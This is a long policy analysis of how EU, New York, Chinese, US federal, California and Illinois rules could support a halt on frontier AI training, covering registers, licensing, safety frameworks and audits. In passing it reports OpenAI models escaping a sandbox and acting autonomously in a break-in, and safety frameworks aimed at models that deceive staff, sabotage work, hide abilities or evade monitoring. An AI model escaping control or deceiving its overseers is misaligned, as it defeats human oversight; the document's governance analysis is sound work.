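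Article 2(8)'s exemption for research and development before a model is placed on the market is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training ends. The provisions are most consistent for a model that the developer intends to sell in the EU. Its provider must notify early and, under the rules for systemic-risk models, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including before release. For a model with no planned release, Article 2(8) gives the developer a reason not to notify during the whole training run, which is when a halt is supposed to take effect.

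Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer has built specifically for scientific research and uses only for that. If an AI company claimed this exemption for a model built to do AI research, Pistillo thinks it would not apply, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and much of the work in an AI company aims at a better product.

The AI Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific when it uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. It puts product development in a pilot plant or in full-scale production in a separate category. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure, but not a system built to make the company's chips run more efficiently.

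The analogy helps but has limits. Scientific research can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and the EU's data protection law takes a broad view of it that includes privately funded research and technological development. A model's purpose is also hard to determine. An internal model might discover a new learning method, which looks like science, and the company might then use that method to train its next product. If a court accepted the broad view, the exemption could cover some systems that automate AI research, the systems that ControlAI and the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill most want to forbid.

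Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. Because the use must be exclusive, a company cannot take a commercial chatbot out of the Act by also selling it to a defense ministry. But a government that built a separate system for its armed forces could keep it off the EU's register. MIRI's draft agreement would not allow this omission, because each government would promise not to build superintelligence itself.

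### New York's register of companies

New York registers developers. Under the amended RAISE Act, each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The statement identifies the company and its owners. This requirement begins when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Because New York registers developers rather than models, it avoids part of the European argument about in-house models. A company that sells a frontier chatbot in New York and has enough revenue belongs on the list, even if it never releases its strongest model. Ownership information could also support a halt. If two apparently unrelated companies each planned a training run just below a legal ceiling, an official could check whether the same investors controlled both and whether they meant to combine the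 results.

But the office will not learn from the registration which models a company has, how large they are or what it will train next. Companies below the revenue threshold, such as a well-funded laboratory without products, do not have to register. The example run is also too small for New York's compute threshold. If the developer had trained nothing larger, it would have to notify the EU in February but would not appear in New York's register.

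### What a halt register would add

| What officials would need to know | EU notification | New York registration |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Providers of systemic-risk models | Large frontier developers and their owners |
| Models | Systemic-risk models | Not listed |
| Models kept in-house | Disputed | Company listed, model not |
| Planned training runs | Only as evidence that a model will meet the condition | Not listed |
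| Chips and data centers | Not listed | Not listed |

The most serious gap is that neither register covers hardware. Both depend on developers to come forward, and officials have no independent list to check against what developers tell them. To find an unreported model, they have to rely on a leak, a complaint or a suspiciously high benchmark score. If data center operators had to report their chips and largest customers, inspectors could look for large clusters that matched no notified model. ControlAI's compute license would produce such a list, and MIRI's draft would go further by moving the chips into monitored facilities.

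A register of planned runs would also have to track changes to those plans. A developer may add data halfway through or use far more compute than expected on reinforcement learning. Article 52 requires evidence that the model meets the condition, and that evidence would look much the same whether the example run's final total were 1.2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because both exceed the 10^25 threshold. Under a halt with a ceiling between those totals, the run would be legal only at the lower one.

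The EU is ahead of New York in checking what companies tell it. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, request access to a model for its own tests and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the first requests for documents came on August 24 and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties.

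Enforcement powers probably matter here, because cooperation was inconsistent without them. In March, Bertuzzi reported that an AI Office official had complained about larger providers hesitating to share information, including the data summary they were already required to publish.

But testing a model is a poor way to find out how much computation went into it, and the AI Office can't test a model it has never heard of. Officials also depend on companies for much of their safety evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers still partly define what counts as "frontier" and decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These teams could compare a company's notice with the training run itself, if the company admitted them.

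Governments would also have to share their information. The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, and an EU notification does not automatically go to New York or Washington. A developer could report a model in Brussels, register its company in New York and train somewhere else, and no one official might know all three facts. Sharing between governments therefore comes early in MIRI's sequence.

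Cooperation of this kind has some political support. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed up. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backs the idea and that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, wants national AI safety organizations to work together more closely. However, the United States opposes international regulation, and most of the companies a shared register would need to cover are American.

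## Permission before release: China's model filing and US voluntary testing

A register shows officials what a developer is doing, but to make the developer wait they need a license. Four marks separate a license from weaker procedures:

- The authority's consent comes first, and the activity is illegal until then.
- The authority can refuse.
- Its consent carries conditions.
- It can revoke the consent later.

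A notification has none of these four marks, while ControlAI's proposed training license would have them all and would apply before a large training run begins. No rule now in force requires anything similar. China's filing procedure comes closest, but it controls the release of a service, not the training of a model. The United States has had a voluntary testing procedure since June 2026, which several critics regard as a disguised license.

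### Who has to file in China

China's rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces in English. Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization," meaning roughly those that could influence what many people think or help them organize, such as a chatbot open to everyone. This test is older than the Measures, and according to the law firm Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI rules, it also determines which providers of recommendation algorithms and deepfake tools must file.

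Article 17 requires such a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under rules from 2022. Those rules let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts, so as written, the filing is closer to a notification. In practice, the authorities have built a stricter procedure on the same article, the generative AI service filing, which a provider completes before opening the service to the public. Under Article 23, providers must separately obtain an administrative permit wherever another law requires one, which suggests that the drafters did not think of filing as a permit. China's system therefore has the first mark of a license more by administrative practice than by the wording of the Measures.

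### The assessment and its test questions

The Measures do not describe the security assessment. The details come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A similar national standard took effect on November 1, 2025.

Under the 2024 document, the provider writes or collects at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to violating trade secrets. Assessors, who may be the provider's own staff, ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should decline to answer, and it must decline at least 95% of those asked. A third set has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, and it may decline no more than 5% of those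 asked. This last test prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

Assessors also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed problems.

The provider applies through the cyberspace office of its province or city, and the national office completes the filing. In February 2026, Beijing officials said the average time had fallen to two months and credited one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is the city's own figure, and companies elsewhere may wait longer.

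A company that builds an app directly on a filed model registers with the local office and does not need a national filing. This is similar to ControlAI's application license. Once an app is running, its provider must display the underlying model's name and filing number, so users can see whether the model went through the procedure.

### How many services have filed

The newest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20. By the end of October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were added in September and October.

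MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. Another 497 filings followed in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations have more than doubled since the new year. Beijing had 216 filed models in February, more than a quarter of the national total at the time.

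These are counts of services, many of which don't involve frontier models. The total includes assistants that run on a phone, for example, so it is a poor guide to how many powerful models China has. But it shows that officials can process several hundred applications a year.

### Refusal, conditions and revocation

The second mark is hard to check from outside, because the Cyberspace Administration announces the services that complete filing but not how many failed or gave up. The pass marks would mean little if no service ever fell short of them, so it is reasonable to conclude that the authorities can refuse an application, though not to guess how often they do. They can also hold up an application without formally refusing it.

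The Measures require providers to use lawfully sourced data and models, label generated images and video, protect what users type in, and handle complaints. Providers that discover illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Under Article 19, they must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request and give them technical help. Approval appears to cover particular uses. Apple completed a filing in November to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

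Article 21 allows the authorities to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the circumstances are serious. They can also have foreign services that break the rules blocked. China does enforce its AI rules. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's July 2026 AI bulletin, the Cyberspace Administration reported that month that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products. Most of these were probably small apps, so the figure is no evidence that officials would suspend a leading company's best model.

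In practice, China's filing has the first, third and fourth marks, and very probably the second. Although it is called a filing, it is a license to offer a service to the public.

### What the filing leaves out

A halt would require officials to look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research or escape from a test environment. China's assessment mainly covers a model's outputs and training data. The first requirement in Article 4 of the Measures is to uphold "Core Socialist Values," and the rest of the article covers discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and accuracy. A model could do well on all the test questions and still be able to break into computer networks, provided it refused users' requests for help doing so.

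A bigger problem is that developers need permission only after training, before they release a model to the public. Suppose the developer in the earlier examples were Chinese. It could start its training run on March 1 without asking anyone, finish on May 31 and then apply. If approval took the Beijing average, it could open its chatbot to the public around the end of July. During those two months, its staff could already use the finished model to write code and plan experiments.

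Article 2 makes this lawful. The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023) also read the provision as excluding research and internal applications. China's wording leaves very little room for argument about models kept in-house, unlike the EU's rules. A company could also stay outside the Measures by serving only customers abroad.

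Article 7 requires providers to train their models on lawful data and to respect intellectual property. But this duty falls on providers of public services, and officials get a chance to check it only when the company applies, after training is over. If they find a serious fault, they can keep the service off the market, but the developer still has the weights.

The Measures also regulate services but do not mention publishing model weights. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A company that uses such a model in a chatbot for the Chinese public has to file or register, but suspending that chatbot would not affect copies already downloaded elsewhere.

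### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China has since extended its rules without closing these gaps. An amended Cybersecurity Law, adopted on October 28, 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, added a clause on AI safety and development, according to Merits & Tree's October 2025 bulletin. The clause commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. This puts AI safety into a national law, which ranks above the ministries' interim measures, but the clause does not require permission for training.

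The other changes concern new kinds of service. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules for AI that imitates human companionship or personality. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that providers must meet security requirements throughout a service's life, from deployment through upgrades to termination. The rules took effect in July, when the authorities also announced filings for seven services that run on phones. By October the first filing for a human-like service had appeared in the official notices.

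A broader law may follow. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced in July that it would speed up work on an AI law. Such a law could regulate development as well as public services, but the government has not committed to that.

### The American order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to China's model filing. It directs officials to look for a dangerous capability but gives them no power to refuse a model's release.

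Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model, even one still under development, meets that definition. Developers can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." They can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

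Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. An earlier draft offered the government 90 days before public launch. Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The Washington Times (2026) reports that opposition to the draft was attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, but that OpenAI supported the order.

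Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement anyway without statutory authority, and the order relies on none.

### How the government has applied it

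The testing soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which led the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes these events.

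The agencies had not finished the framework at that point. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* dates its completion to early August. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

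In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report, also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

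The order and the government's conduct give different answers on each mark of a license:

| Mark | In the order | In practice, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent first | A developer may release a model without asking | OpenAI delayed its broad launch for about two weeks |
| Refusal | No power to refuse | The government asked for a limited release, and OpenAI agreed |
| Conditions | Only those a developer accepts | The government had a part in deciding who got early access |
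| Revocation | None | The Commerce Department used separate export powers against Anthropic |

Commentators with different politics have concluded that this amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result involuntary preapproval. Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains how incentives could produce it without any legal duty. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the early users, so a company that cooperates may gain an advantage with important customers. Reddy acknowledges that a developer could decline and the framework would become irrelevant, but finds this unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

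That seems to describe the pressure on companies correctly, but there is little evidence of a settled system, largely one delayed launch and one use of export controls. OpenAI had reportedly supported the order, so it may have cooperated partly because it agreed with the aim. No company has publicly tested what happens when it refuses a request under the framework.

Even if the critics are right, informal permission would be a weak basis for a halt. Developers cannot plan around secret criteria, and a company harmed by an informal request may have no formal decision to challenge in court. The arrangement also depends on a president who could lose interest in it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes it as part of a "shadow AI policy," made through individual interventions without clear rules. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*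 argues that a mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities. Such a benchmark could be useful for a halt, although it would have to measure much more than cyber skills.

### Two readings of China's system

China already has much of what the American order lacks: a legal basis, offices across the country, published rules and companies used to waiting for approval. On an optimistic reading, the government could turn its filing into a safety requirement for release by changing what it tests.

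Article 16 of the Measures tells the authorities to write further rules for different types and grades of service, and they have already extended the filing system to phones and artificial companions. TC260-003 also advises providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI that could help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. It sets no pass mark for any of these. A future standard could add one, and providers would then have to test for such abilities before launch.

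The number of applications would not be an obstacle either. Epoch AI expected a limited number of models worldwide to exceed California's threshold by the start of 2027, and China completed more than four times that many filings in September and October alone. But judging whether a frontier model could escape human control is far harder than marking answers to 1,000 questions, and it would take different experts.

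The less hopeful reading treats the filing as a tool of information control. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes it as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute is arguing against government vetting in the United States, so it has a reason to stress the worst features of the Chinese example, but the text of the Measures largely supports its description. A service that could influence public opinion has to file even if its model is weak, while a far more capable system used only by a company's researchers is exempt. This rule is sensible for controlling what citizens might read but poorly suited to guarding against what a system might do.

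The Measures also promote AI by encouraging independent innovation in algorithms and chips, more efficient use of computing resources and larger stocks of training data. Beijing's officials present their large number of filings and shorter waiting times as achievements for the local economy. An office praised for helping applicants through quickly would need very different instructions before it could be relied on to turn away the country's leading developers.

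The two readings are compatible because one concerns what the Chinese state can do and the other what it wants. The filing is good evidence that a government can make hundreds of AI providers wait for consent, but poor evidence that Beijing would use the same power against superintelligence, since officials have never had to give up a strategic advantage to enforce it. For the filing to serve a halt, Article 2 would have to be rewritten, as new test questions alone would not make the duty to apply begin before training or cover models the public will never use.

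## Self-written safety frameworks compared with license conditions

Chinese officials set the requirements a chatbot must meet before release. In California, a large AI developer writes its own safety framework, a public document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, and the law requires the developer to follow it. A license condition also binds a developer, but the licensing authority sets the standard and the developer cannot change it alone.

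Suppose a developer with enough revenue to fall under California's full requirements plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations from March 1 to the end of May. Under a license, the developer could lose its permission to train if it skipped a required outside test in mid-April. Under California's law, it might promise the same test in its framework, but it could drop the test from the framework on April 10, keep training, and publish the new version with its reasons by May 10.

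### What California requires

The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten topics. A framework must describe how the developer approaches:

- following national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
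- bringing in outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure its own staff carry out these processes
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

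The list covers most of what a regulator would want to know, but it contains no minimum standard. According to the official bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company that stops work on a model that helps a novice make a pathogen could comply, and so could a company that stops only at a model that makes one unaided.

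A developer violates state law if it fails to follow its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, but the state can't revoke a developer's license because the law doesn't require one.

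Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed risk assessments of in-house models from the public disclosure rules.

Developers now send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They must send a summary every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

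This duty is among the more useful parts of the law for a halt because it regularly informs officials about models that a company may never sell. It is still disputed whether the EU's notification duty covers such models. However, a summary can arrive long after a company starts using a model. If the developer in the example had just filed a summary when it began using its new model in-house on June 1, the next would not be due until the end of August. The office also has no power to approve or reject the summaries.

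It also has no routine way to check the contents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against making SB 53 the national rule, but the first public dispute under the law fits its description well.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

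OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework since 2023. A High model can remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

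OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model reached the High level, though it had no definitive proof. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. In one, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with about 53% for the previous Codex model.

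Under the framework, a High rating calls for several kinds of protection. If employees use the model heavily for research, OpenAI should have safeguards in case it deceives them, sabotages their work or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

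OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had already called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

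Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy," and reported that US government testers saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

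OpenAI was monitoring its employees' use of the model, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI probably broke it.

OpenAI used two standards of proof, which is the weakest part of its answer. It assumed dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but it treated the lack of evidence for autonomy as reason enough not to apply the safeguards. A regulator writing a license condition could have specified in advance how to treat inconclusive tests, but here the company decided this itself, in a note published on the day of the release.

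A court might not have accepted that note as conclusive. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. A judge would have had to decide what the text required when OpenAI released the model.

No judge appears to have considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no lawsuit or penalty over the complaint has become public. Attorney General Rob Bonta has been hiring AI specialists for an oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Mission Local reports that Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but that was a separate event involving other models.

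### A pledge to stop

The break-in in July raised the harder question of whether the models involved had reached "Critical," the level above High in the same framework. For cybersecurity, this level includes a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several specialists who thought the models in the break-in had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. The Midas Project also renewed its February charge, because the models had reportedly worked on their own for days.

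In August OpenAI paused training, saying that Astra, an unreleased model with no part in the break-in, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This is the best evidence that a self-written framework can restrain a company, because OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work without being ordered to. But the company chose when to apply the rating and when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

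It is also unclear whether California could have enforced the promise to halt. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The company could therefore argue that the pledge to halt was one of these voluntary practices, and that breaking it would not violate the duty to follow the designated framework. The attorney general might answer that publishing such a pledge without meaning to keep it misleads the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but that would be much harder to prove than a breach of a license condition.

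### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois has tried to fix the problem of verification by requiring an annual independent third-party audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in July 2026, otherwise largely copies California's framework rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing their reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million.

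Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. In the Codex dispute, an auditor could have checked which safeguards OpenAI had in place and whether its staff had read the rule the same way before the release. The public would then have had more evidence than a system card and a watchdog's suspicions.

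Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the audit concerns compliance with the Illinois act's framework requirements. If a company's framework allows it to train a model that its own engineers cannot control, and the company follows that framework, an auditor could find it in compliance. The developer also hires the auditor. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the risk of a lenient report, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to avoid disputing an ambiguous clause.

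Timing also limits how useful audits are for a halt. A three-month training run can begin and end between two annual audits, and the auditor has no power to stop it.

### The European version

The EU AI Act gives a regulator more to enforce, because Article 55 imposes duties that apply whatever a company's own framework says. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Commission can therefore find that a company broke the law even if it followed its own framework.

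Most large providers rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that offers one way to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, requires signatories to write a framework and submit it to the AI Office. The framework must address four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

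For these risks, the company defines tiers, usually levels of capability. It must forecast when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. This forecast would be valuable to an authority enforcing a halt, which could learn months ahead that a company expected to build something far more capable.

The company also sets acceptance criteria, the tests by which it decides whether a model's remaining risk is tolerable, and must leave a safety margin. It commits to continue developing, using or selling the model only if the risks are acceptable under those criteria. On paper, this general commitment not to proceed with development if the risks are unacceptable goes further than California's law, but in practice the company both sets the criteria and judges whether its model meets them.

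Martino Lena points out that the Code requires companies to justify some of their choices but lets them decide how much to explain and what counts as a good reason. For example, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but deployed the model anyway, relying on its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The company added that it would not accept any further loss. The decision may have been reasonable, but a license condition could have set the minimum before anyone knew how the new model would score.

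*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail.

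### The AI Office's staff and first requests

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety team has 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team has 34. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff to handle its new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

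These numbers are small for judging whether several of the world's richest companies have set their risk tiers correctly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major accident. That seems sensible, because thirty-eight specialists could follow half a dozen companies fairly closely, but not every company with a general-purpose model.

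The office used its new powers quickly. Its letters of August 24 were titled "Simple request for information," but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. They showed that the office expected companies to have checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted the required documentation and appointed a representative. Companies also had to have signed the Code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way.

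Fines can reach 3% of turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion. A fine that large could affect decisions that a $1 million penalty would not. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider yet, but four months is a short time. When it began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened several cases within the first year, and none of those led to a fine in that time.

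President Trump has threatened the EU over its penalties on American technology companies, so a large fine would also have political consequences for the EU. The Commission can go beyond fines and restrict a model's sale, but it must first find a serious risk itself.

### Could a framework permit superintelligence?

In California, a company could probably build superintelligence legally under a safety framework it wrote itself. It could write that it intends to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, describe its tests and safeguards, and publish the document. SB 53 does not prohibit such a system or require an official to approve the plan. The company would break the law if it skipped its own tests or lied about them, but not merely by building the system.

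The statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and it lists an AI evading human control among those risks. A single page announcing that the company would accept those risks would hardly qualify. But a long and serious document could meet the definition even if its safeguards were unlikely to work on a superintelligence, because the law sets no standard for how well they must work.

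The highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework covers a model "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects." The model could work alone for long periods, and people monitoring it could not reliably rule out that it was escaping their control. By most definitions, such a model would be a superintelligence or very near one.

The framework's rules on accepting risk do not forbid OpenAI from building this model. If the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, it may approve the model for further development and internal use. If it judges the risk too high, it will not deploy the model without more safeguards, but the passage does not expressly require it to stop development. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and open to substantial change.

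OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* is stricter because it requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even one the company never plans to release. But OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees that decision. Under a license, an outside authority would make the final decision.

In the EU, a company could write a similar framework but would face more legal risk, because the AI Office could decide that the framework's criteria for acceptable risk were too loose to satisfy Article 55. The Act does not explicitly ban building superintelligence, so the office would have to show that the particular model's risks were unacceptable or that the company had handled them inadequately.

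Defenders of these laws can reply that "adequate" has no fixed meaning. Auditors in Illinois will compare companies and publish what they find, which may make a weak framework embarrassing or hard to defend. The AI Office can revise its expectations as it learns more, and Martino Lena proposes that it keep a public list of the decisions every provider must disclose. If nobody could show how to keep a superintelligence under control, a strict regulator could conclude that no safeguards for one were adequate, which would come close to a ban without any legislature having passed one.

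This argument is strongest in Europe, where the regulator can judge the substance of a framework and impose a fine large enough to matter. It is much weaker in the American states. California's attorney general can enforce what a company has promised but cannot make it promise more. Illinois's audits may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since an auditor can more easily show that a company broke a precise one.

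Companies can also loosen their own standards. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as a core risk category and might relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar high-risk model without them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. If regulators judge adequacy by "industry best practice", the companies they supervise can lower that standard together.

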